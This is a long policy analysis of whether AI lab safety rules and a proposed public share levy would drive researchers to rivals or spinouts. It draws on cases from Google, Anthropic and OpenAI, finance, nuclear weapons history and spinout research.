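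Noam Shazeer is one of the two researchers who came close to saying this. He and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, built a chatbot called Meena at Google. According to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Google's executives refused to release it because of concerns about safety and fairness. The pair left in 2021 and founded Character.ai. Shazeer gave his own account to Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), saying that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" and that the founders wanted to "maximally accelerate".

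The other is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was working at Google on a later chatbot, LaMDA. "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA," he said in a podcast interview covered in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He estimated that about half of his colleagues thought it would never be safe. He left and co-founded Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips.

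Neither case clearly shows a safety rule driving someone out. Shazeer spoke of the company's brand, and Suleyman's colleagues also worried that a chatbot would hurt Google's search business. Both men objected to Google's refusal to release a product, and nobody had stopped their research. I found no researcher who said they left a frontier lab because its written safety policy was too strict.

Still, Shazeer's case shows that a release ban can leak too. He left Meena behind at Google and trained another model. In 2023 he said that the model Character.ai was then offering had cost about $2 million in computing to train the year before. At that price, a ban on releasing one model does little to stop its makers from releasing a similar one elsewhere. A frontier model now costs far more to train, so a small team would find this much harder.

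### Why few people would say so

Researchers who resign because a lab is too careful have a reason not to say so, since they would be telling every future employer, regulator and journalist that they found safety rules a nuisance. Resigning because a lab is too careless instead brings sympathy and occasionally a large audience, with as many as 115 million views. Researchers who leave over safety rules could say that they wanted to move faster, work in a smaller team or choose their own research. Any of those might also be true, and people may not know themselves how much a rule contributed.

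Shazeer gave his interview two years after he left Google, by which time ChatGPT's success had made caution about chatbots look like a business mistake. Someone who left a lab in 2026 because of its safety rules might not publicly explain why until 2028, if ever.

So the shortage of such statements is only weak evidence that strict rules rarely drive people away.

### How strict labs change who leaves

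A safety rule can change which researchers leave a lab without much changing how many leave. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, of whom 60 like strict rules, 100 don't care and 40 dislike them. In an ordinary year, 10% of each group leaves. After the lab adopts a strict rule, the share leaving falls to 5% among those who like strict rules, stays at 10% among the indifferent, and rises to 30% among those who dislike them. Total departures rise from 20 to 25 a year, while departures among those who dislike strict rules rise from 4 to 12.

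| Attitude to strict rules | Researchers | Leave in an ordinary year | Leave in the year after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like them | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Don't care | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Dislike them | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 25 |

Total departures rise by only five, which a lab could easily mistake for chance, but the share of leavers who dislike strict rules rises from a fifth to almost half. Economists call this sorting, and it means that the researchers who reach unconstrained labs may be the least cautious and the most willing to restart the work that the rule stopped.

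Views on safety also affect which companies people join. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Much of his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), discusses whether people focused on safety should work at AI companies at all.

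Growth and money weaken this sorting. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei worried about recruits who came for the money rather than for the mission. A strict lab that has recently hired thousands of people at very high pay probably has more staff who would leave over a rule than it did when it was small.

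Careful people also leave strict labs. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, moved to OpenAI in February 2026 as head of preparedness, a role responsible for preparing for severe risks from its models. VKTR reports that he wrote of a risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of how little time was left to prevent it. He wasn't leaving to escape caution, and although one case doesn't refute a tendency for less cautious researchers to leave, it is a reason not to assume that everyone who leaves a strict lab is reckless.

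### What happened to disciplined financial advisers

Finance has much better data on whether people whom strict firms reject end up at tolerant ones. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) followed roughly 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States at any time between 2005 and 2015. Regulators publish each adviser's employers and disciplinary history, so they could see who had a record of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments or trading without permission, and where those advisers worked next. They compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, which rules out many other explanations for why some lost their jobs.

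About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Their new employers tended to have more misconduct on record already. By hiring these advisers, these firms undid part of the punishment imposed by stricter firms and put clients at risk, because past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

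The comparison with AI is loose. These advisers had harmed clients and mostly lost their jobs against their will, while a researcher who dislikes a safety rule has done nothing wrong and chooses whether to leave. So the 44% is not an estimate of the leakage rate in AI. But one difference suggests leakage could be worse in AI. The firms that hired disciplined advisers paid less and were less desirable places to work, which gave advisers a reason to behave. An unconstrained AI lab may pay more than the constrained one and have more chips.

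### Anthropic's slowdown as a live test

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic began something close to an experiment on its own staff. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the preceding months. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, mainly from the teams that build its models.

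A career pretraining researcher who now has to work on monitoring is in a fairly similar position to the imaginary project leader, though the constraint is milder than a ban. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The announcement also did not make the staff poorer. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which would add $700,000 to a $10 million holding.

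No researcher appears to have publicly left over these changes by 5 December, but five days is far too short to learn anything from that, and even six weeks may be. SignalFire's figures imply that about a fifth of Anthropic's earlier hires left within two years, or roughly 11% a year. At that rate, about one of 100 reassigned people would leave in any six weeks for ordinary reasons, and about 11 would leave in a year. If the reassignment doubled their departures, 21 or 22 would leave in the year. The difference between their departures and those of 100 similar colleagues who stayed on the model-building teams would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

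Two other things will make the result harder to interpret. Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for some months after going public, so a burst of departures in the spring of 2027 might only mean that people could finally sell. Also, if Anthropic moved mostly volunteers, it moved the people least likely to object. Anthropic knows who volunteered and who has since left, and could publish the comparison without naming anyone.

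### When a public owner cut pay

The United States has combined public ownership with strict limits before, although those limits were on pay. After the 2008 financial crisis the government held about 80% of the insurer AIG, 61% of General Motors and a third of Citigroup, while most of their competitors had no government owner. In February 2009 Congress ordered limits on pay at companies that had received bailouts. The Treasury put a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, in charge of pay at the seven companies that had received the most help.

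In October 2009 Feinberg cut cash pay for the 25 best-paid employees at each company by about 90% on average, and their total pay by about half. He gave them much of the remaining pay in shares they could not sell for years. The companies had warned that their best people would leave. In March 2010 Feinberg reported that about 85% of the executives covered by his rulings were still there.

That is encouraging for a public owner, but the figure comes from the official who set the limits, and it has no comparison group. It covers only five months, in the worst job market for decades. It also leaves out everyone who resigned before October, although the news had made clear since February that limits were coming. Researchers at a frontier lab in 2026 would have far more offers than a banker had in 2009. Two of the companies, Bank of America and Citigroup, also escaped Feinberg's rules by repaying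 enough aid in December 2009.

### What a 50% share levy would do to one researcher

The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate sets no pay limits, but it would cut the value of employees' shares. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has 1 billion shares, each worth $1,000. A researcher owns 4,000 vested shares and will receive another 6,000 if she stays. Under the bill, the lab would issue 1 billion new shares to the public fund without payment, which would halve her fraction of the company.

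Her loss in dollars depends on what we assume about the company's total value. If investors think the lab is worth as much as before, the price per share also halves. If they expect the fund to hold back profitable work, the price falls further. They might instead decide that government ownership makes the lab safer or better connected, which would reduce her loss.

| Total value of the lab | Price per share | Her vested shares | Her unvested shares |
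|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, before the levy | $1,000 | $4 million | $6 million |
| $1 trillion, after the levy | $500 | $2 million | $3 million |
| $800 billion, after the levy | $400 | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| $1.1 trillion, after the levy | $550 | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |

The loss on her vested shares may make her angry, but it gives her no financial reason to leave, because she bears it wherever she works. Before the levy, though, a rival had to offer her about $6 million to replace the unvested shares she would lose by resigning. If the lab's value is unchanged, $3 million is now enough. The levy would make every employee with unvested shares cheaper to hire away, including those who don't object to the fund's safety rules.

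The discount would matter most to rivals that the levy did not cover. A spinout could offer shares that the levy had not yet diluted, but a sensible recruit would value them below their current price, since the spinout would also owe the levy once its sales passed the threshold. The researcher's own lab could try to keep her by awarding another 6,000 shares, worth $3 million. When those vested, it would have to issue 6,000 more to the fund, so her $3 million raise would dilute its other shareholders by $6 million.

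## What does a departing researcher carry, and will it matter once AI does the research?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab takes what she knows and often a few colleagues, but the trained models, data and chips stay behind. Large rivals already have their own, so she may leak more by joining one of them than by founding a small lab. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do a growing share of the research. For now, this probably makes losing one of the best judges of ideas more serious for a lab, and losing almost anyone else less serious.

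### What leaves

Training methods are usually the easiest thing to carry. A researcher can often explain one in an afternoon, and her new colleagues can start testing it that week. Anthropic's founders took a lot of this knowledge out of OpenAI and had a working chatbot about 18 months later. Some of what they knew was already public, since OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3.

A method also needs settings that work at scale, such as how much each training step changes the model and how much text to process at once. Settings that suit a small model can ruin a large one, and a lab that discovers this at full size has wasted a very expensive run. A researcher who remembers what worked at her old lab can spare her new employer that expense.

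Labs seem to think that facts like these would help a rival even without any files. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company would rather cut too much than too little, so this doesn't show how valuable the facts were. But the facts were meant for a written report, and an employee could remember many of them after leaving.

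Knowledge of what failed is harder for outsiders to notice. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for solving a problem, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the rival tests them in random order, it will find the right one after 5.5 months on average. If a new hire already knows that six of the ideas fail, the average drops to 2.5 months. The rival has copied nothing, and an outsider could see only that it skipped six experiments.

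Judgment about what to try next is the hardest of these to define and may be the most valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind its GPT-6 Astra model. Google was presumably paying partly for judgment when it spent more than $2 billion to get Shazeer and part of his team back.

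Researchers also have contacts who may follow them. Soon after John Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic, two of his AlphaFold colleagues did the same. Former colleagues can also be a source of information before they move. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If the allegation is true, some knowledge leaked through candidates who may never have changed jobs, and a count of moves would miss any who didn't.

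### What stays behind

A departing researcher leaves the trained model behind. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are on the employer's computers, and nobody can memorize them. Copying the files would be theft, a separate problem. Shazeer and de Freitas, for example, had to train a new model at Character.ai. The training data stays too, although a researcher may remember which sources improved a model and which were a waste of money.

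A departing researcher also leaves behind computing power, which the old employer soon uses for something else. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. If a public owner ordered a lab to halt a project and the project's leader left, the lab would probably do much the same, moving the chips to work the owner allowed.

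Internal tools are less visible but can take years to build. At OpenAI, the systems for running experiments were complicated enough that several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with them. Much of a researcher's skill with one lab's tools may be useless at another.

A team's routines stay at the developer unless enough of the team leaves. Axios points out that research programs depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for a long time. When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together, they probably brought some shared habits that none of them could have brought alone.

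### What bomb designers could not write down

Some of what researchers carry is tacit knowledge, know-how from practice that is hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, who say explicit knowledge can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means", such as documents, while tacit knowledge can't be, or not completely. A list of training settings is explicit knowledge, while a feeling that a training run is about to go wrong, hours before the graphs show it, is tacit.

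MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. If all design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the bomb would, in an important but limited sense, be uninvented. Physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to relearn much of the craft by trial and error.

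MacKenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from the history of bomb programs and from interviews with American designers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

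Those four years are a poor measure of how long tacit knowledge takes to rebuild, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Britain is a closer parallel to researchers changing labs, because it had both a description of the bomb and several scientists with practical experience from the American project. Its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project and led to a significantly different design.

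The British case suggests that a few experienced people aren't enough to recreate a whole program. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements for a bomb, including nuclear material, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A researcher who founds an AI company needs a similar range of resources.

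Computers did not remove the need for experienced people either. By the 1990s American weapon designers used programs with up to a million lines of code, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs could not replace human judgment. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country. After the United States stopped full nuclear tests, its laboratories used simulations and smaller experiments to help train a new generation of designers. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment.

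When a safety rule halts research, researchers who stay at the constrained lab and work on something else slowly lose their skill at the halted work, which makes the halt more lasting. But if they leave and continue the work elsewhere, they keep the skill and teach it to other people.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI researchers publish much more than bomb designers did. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper, at a level of detail that the Soviet Union needed a spy to get about the atomic bomb. Google's rivals have been building on the transformer since.

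AI companies can also learn from one another's products, whereas nobody could buy an atomic bomb and take it apart. Some developers release their models' weights, which anyone can download, study and train further. When a developer keeps the weights secret, a competitor can still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them.

Trial and error is also faster in AI. A small training experiment can take hours, so a rival can rebuild a lot of practical skill in a few months. Rival labs start with more experience than the Soviet designers, who had never built a bomb. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all trained many large models and already have most of the skills, so one sentence from a new colleague may be all they need. They might soon have worked out the same thing themselves, in which case the leak only saved them time.

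The comparison holds best for the largest training runs, which are expensive, infrequent and mostly secret. Few people have run one, and nobody can practice on their own. The comparison is weakest for small models and published methods, where a departing researcher may have little to tell her new employer that it couldn't have read.

MacKenzie and Spinardi made an exception for crude bombs, which they thought people willing to take short cuts could build fairly quickly. Likewise, a small AI company may not need to match its founders' old lab if a cruder version of the forbidden system is dangerous enough.

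### The same idea at a large rival and at a spinout

The value of an idea depends on how much computing power its new owner can apply it to. Suppose a researcher knows a training method that doubles the value of computing power, so that $1 of computing does what $2 did before. The gain is:

gain = computing budget × (multiplier − 1)

An idea that doubles what a developer gets from its computing gives a large lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing the equivalent of another $10 billion. The same researcher with the same idea would give a spinout that spends $100 million a year the equivalent of another $100 million, one hundredth as much.

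The large lab may already use a similar method, so the table includes a case in which the newcomer improves it by only 5%. It also includes a spinout that can spend $2 billion on computing. The multipliers are invented, and measuring what firms gain from such hires is much harder.

| New employer | Yearly computing budget | Multiplier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival without the method | $10 billion | 2 | $10 billion |
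| Large rival with a similar method | $10 billion | 1.05 | $500 million |
| Well-funded spinout | $2 billion | 2 | $2 billion |
| Small spinout | $100 million | 2 | $100 million |

Even a 1% improvement at the large rival would be worth as much as the doubling at the small spinout. The well-funded spinout, however, would gain four times as much as the rival that already had a similar method. A spinout whose founders can raise billions of dollars is therefore closer in this respect to a large lab than to an ordinary start-up.

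Spending on computing is an imperfect measure of danger, though. Doubling takes the small spinout from $100 million to the equivalent of $200 million, which the large labs passed long ago. It takes the large rival from $10 billion to the equivalent of $20 billion, which might be more than anyone has used before. If new dangers appear mainly at the frontier, the move to the large rival adds more than 100 times as much danger as the move to the spinout.

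The size of the leak also depends on how each company uses the method. A spinout might exist only to continue the forbidden research and spend its whole $100 million on it. If the large rival spent 1% of its computing on that research, its gain would also be $100 million, and the two moves would leak equally. Managers at a large lab may also not be interested in a new researcher's old project.

Still, these numbers make the Sanders bill's gap for new companies with few sales look less serious. The bill would cover every large American lab, where a departing researcher could probably do the most with what she knows. A public owner with a stake in only one lab would leave a larger gap.

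### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI explains that the estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so 26% is a rough figure.

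OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that without help, the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better suited to agents.

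The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher whose main skill is monitoring training runs therefore now has less to offer a rival with good agents, while an engineer who knows how to serve a large model cheaply still has a lot to offer.

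All this activity seems to be speeding up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other labs' models. METR also had no control group, such as a similar lab working without AI.

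### Why the leak might shrink

As agents do more of the work, more of the know-how may end up in models and records that the employer owns. Something like this has already happened at OpenAI, where attendance at sessions for troubleshooting experiments fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main help channels and, as far as OpenAI knows, did not take them to another channel run by people. Researchers used to learn from colleagues how to fix a broken experiment, but now an agent often fixes it and the researcher may never find out how.

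Agents can also record everything they try. Knowledge of failed experiments used to be scattered among people's notes and memories, but a lab that saves its agents' logs can search them years later. A researcher who resigns loses access to those logs and to the lab's unreleased models.

Researchers seem to value the agents highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a researcher who lost access to good agents by leaving would be giving up a lot.

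This argument is weaker if the researcher joins another frontier lab, which has good agents of its own. It also depends on the old lab's know-how staying inside its models. If a lab trained a model on its own research logs and then sold access to it, customers might get some of that know-how without hiring anyone. And when logs hold what hundreds of researchers used to keep in their heads, a single theft can take much more than one departing researcher could.

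### Why each departure might matter more

The opposite argument is that a few people with good judgment can now direct enough agents to rebuild a whole program. Suppose restarting the halted project in this report's opening example takes 1,000 person-days. The project leader and her two former colleagues would need 333 working days without agents. If agents did 26% of the work, Anthropic's figure for August, 740 person-days would remain and the team would need 247 working days. If agents did 90%, the team would need only 33.

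This calculation ignores the time people spend supervising agents, which can be considerable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The calculation also assumes that the agents never delay the three researchers.

The agents themselves would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, three researchers would spend about $2.6 million a year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day, or about $25 million a year for three researchers. Ineffable's first funding round would cover more than 40 years at that higher rate.

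However, experiments cost far more than agents. OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A spinout with talented founders and thousands of agents could still spend months waiting for chips. Large rivals already have chips, so automation probably increases the leak most when researchers move to them.

The argument also depends on people remaining better than agents at deciding what to do, as they still seemed to be in the autumn of 2026. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August, and people still set the company's research priorities. Researchers interviewed for its November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

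That advantage may not last long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing more and more of AI development to AI systems. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI's researchers said its coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

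The leak could grow for a while and then shrink. While good judgment is scarce and agents can do most of the other research work, a constrained lab could lose most of its lead in one line of research if three senior people left. If agents later choose research directions better than people do, those three will have much less to offer a rival that already has such agents. Any secrets they carried would also lose their value sooner, because research would be faster everywhere. By then, being able to buy the best models and the most chips may matter more than employing particular researchers.

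Rules on automated research could also give people a new reason to leave. By October, OpenAI's agents were averaging 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity per researcher per day. If a public owner banned such agents at one lab, its researchers would have to do work themselves that their friends at other labs could delegate. Some would probably move just to get the agents back, including people who didn't object to the owner's other rules.

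## How much does a developer gain by hiring or being founded by a rival's researchers?

Nobody has measured how much a frontier developer gains by hiring a rival's researchers. At ordinary companies, the average gain from hiring AI staff looks small, and star Wall Street analysts often did worse after changing employers. Spinouts have a better record, at least in older industries such as lasers and disk drives. In AI, Anthropic has caught up with the company its founders left, but most later spinouts and hiring drives haven't reached the frontier.

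### What AI hires add to ordinary companies

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace how AI staff moved between employers. They identified about 1.2 million AI staff by searching job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning". Of the 3,502 companies in their sample, all listed on US stock exchanges, 2,189 had hired AI staff, who came from nearly 16,000 previous employers.

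Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which measures how much AI work its recruits' former employers did. Suppose a retailer takes three of its four AI recruits from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI, and the fourth from a firm where 0.4% do. Its AI pool is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 0.4%, or 1.6%. They then asked whether companies with a larger pool sold more than others in the same industry and year with similar capital, materials and staff.

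A company with twice the AI pool sold only about 0.35% more (a coefficient of 0.005). The paper's headline claim, that the gains are two to three times those from hiring other IT staff, depends on an adjustment for headcount. Earlier studies put the contribution of IT hires at 2% to 3%, against about 0.5% for AI hires here. But IT staff made up about 2% of the workforce in those studies, while AI staff made up only 0.2% in this one. AI hires therefore contributed more relative to their numbers, though their total contribution was smaller.

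Successful companies might attract more recruits from AI-heavy firms, so the recruits might not be causing the higher sales. To address this, Wang and colleagues used two instruments, factors that affect whom a company hires but shouldn't otherwise affect its sales. One was how strictly the states its recruits came from enforced non-compete clauses. The other was the average AI pool of the firms it hired from. The estimates rose slightly, to 0.007 and 0.008, though the team relies only on their direction. I would not put much weight on the second instrument, because a boom in one part of an industry could raise both AI hiring at the source firms and sales at the company that recruits from them. The estimate fell to 0.002 when the team accounted for hires of other IT staff.

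Nearly all the gain seemed to come from recruits whose former employers had flat hierarchies or ran a lot of experiments. Frontier labs seem to fit that description. But the study measured flatness by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of job-title levels, which was capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The result may partly reflect a benefit of hiring from big companies.

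The companies in this sample had only 16 AI employees on average, so one person who had built a recommendation system before could teach them a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in those years, so they could appear only as former employers. Sales are also a poor guide to danger, because they rise at once when a recruit improves a retailer's advertising but might not rise for years after a recruit restarts a lab's halted research project.

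### A few big recipients, but not always the same ones

AI staff increasingly went to a small group of companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of receiving companies took 73.0% of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For other staff, the top tenth's share stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring was becoming closer to other hiring in how concentrated it was.

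The leading companies changed fairly often, though. Li and colleagues defined the core as the most central tenth of companies, where a company becomes central by hiring from other central companies. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the AI core was still there a year later, compared with 90.5% of the core for other staff. At that rate, if a public owner bought stakes in ten core companies, about three would leave the core within a year, and some of the researchers it hoped to cover would be going elsewhere.

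Central companies were also worth more. A rise of one standard deviation in centrality went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, the value of a company's shares and debt minus its cash) the following year, even after Li and colleagues accounted for the size of the company's AI workforce. The link with earnings was weaker and could be chance. Companies whose centrality jumped were later worth about 10% more than similar companies without a jump, but with no clear rise in earnings. Perhaps the recruits brought knowledge that would raise earnings later. Li and colleagues accept that companies with good prospects may instead attract both researchers and investors.

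This study covers only publicly traded companies, so a researcher who went from Google to OpenAI in 2021 does not appear in it. It also stops in 2022, just as ChatGPT was changing who wanted to hire AI researchers and how much they would pay.

### Who uses a recruit's ideas?

Patent citations give a closer look at which ideas a company uses. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, counted how often companies cited an inventor's old patents before and after hiring her, and compared these counts with citations to similar patents whose inventors had not moved. Hiring an inventor raised the company's use of her earlier ideas by about 202% on average. The companies had already cited her patents unusually often before hiring her, so looking only at the years afterwards would have exaggerated the effect.

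Almost half of the increase came from the inventor building on her own earlier work. Inventors at the new company who didn't work with her accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal expected her share to shrink as her colleagues learned from her, but it stayed high for years. If AI labs are similar, a lab that hires a project leader gets much of the benefit only while she stays. Barret Zoph, who has now left OpenAI twice and Thinking Machines once, may have taken much of his value with him each time.

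How much the hiring company learns also depends on what it already knows. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring company relied less on its established methods, when the engineer's expertise was very different from the company's, and when the engineer worked outside the company's main field. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research with a similar explanation, that employees may resist a newcomer's methods when their company's ways of working fit closely together.

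A large lab is therefore unlikely to learn much by hiring a rival's expert in training language models, since that is its own main field. It should learn more from someone who knows a technique it has never tried. A safety rule could create that situation. If a public owner halted a line of research that no other lab had started, the people who had worked on it would have knowledge that rivals lacked.

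### Stars who faded after a move

Wall Street banks that hired star analysts were often disappointed. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked among the best in their fields between 1988 and 1996. In the year after changing banks, 46% of the movers did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The hiring bank's shares fell by an average of 0.74% on the news, and about two-thirds of the movers left again within five years.

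The fall in performance depended heavily on the kind of move. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found the largest declines among analysts who went to less capable firms or moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who went to a more capable firm, or took teammates along, showed no significant decline. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour.

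By this pattern, a researcher who leaves a large lab alone for a small spinout should struggle, while Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who returned to OpenAI together, should have lost little. But the magazine's rankings measured how useful clients found an analyst, not what her new colleagues learned from her. Even if a researcher's own work suffers for two years after she joins a rival, she can immediately tell her new colleagues which experiments failed at her old lab.

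Hiring many stars at once has gone badly too, even when they moved as a group. In 1987 Prudential Securities set out to become a leading investment bank and hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months. It soon ran up losses and fired a quarter of the stars. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its share-trading business took 70 people with him to County NatWest Securities, and most of the stars were gone in less than two years.

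Hiring a star can also hurt existing staff. According to IESE Insight, Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro found that when a star analyst arrives, lower-status colleagues may lose resources, and their work then suffers. At an AI lab, the scarce resource would be chips. If a lab promises a famous recruit a tenth of its computing power, it has to take that from projects already under way, so the gain from hiring her is smaller than her own results suggest.

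### What spinouts inherit

Founders seem to bring more knowledge from their former employers than ordinary recruits do. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, studied the companies that entered the laser industry from its beginnings through 1994 and found that spinouts inherited knowledge from their parent companies that shaped them from the start. Spinouts usually began with a type of laser that the parent already made and survived much longer than other start-ups, according to Thompson and Klepper (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*.

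*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) identified 40 spinouts in the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1997. It measured a company's technical know-how by how much data its drives could hold per square inch, relative to the best in the industry. Parent companies with more know-how had spinouts with more know-how, and only four of the 40 spinouts began with less than their parents had. The spinouts were also more likely to survive than any other kind of newcomer.

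Many of these founders left because their employer wouldn't pursue an idea. In five of the eight laser spinouts that Klepper and Sleeper examined closely, the founders wanted to develop a technology they had worked on but the parent had turned down. Leading disk-drive makers built prototypes of smaller drives but dropped them because existing customers weren't interested, and frustrated engineers left to start companies that made the smaller drives. These employers refused for commercial reasons, but a researcher whose project a public owner halts for safety reasons is in much the same position.

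Agarwal and colleagues found that companies with strong technology had fewer spinouts if they were also quick to take it to market. They suggest that people leave because their company has knowledge it isn't using. If so, a safety rule that forbids a lab from using something it has learned would lead to more spinouts.

A change of owner might prompt spinouts even before the new owner makes any rules. Thompson and Klepper report that spinouts became more common around the time of an acquisition, especially when the buyer came from another industry. A government fund would also be a buyer from outside the industry.

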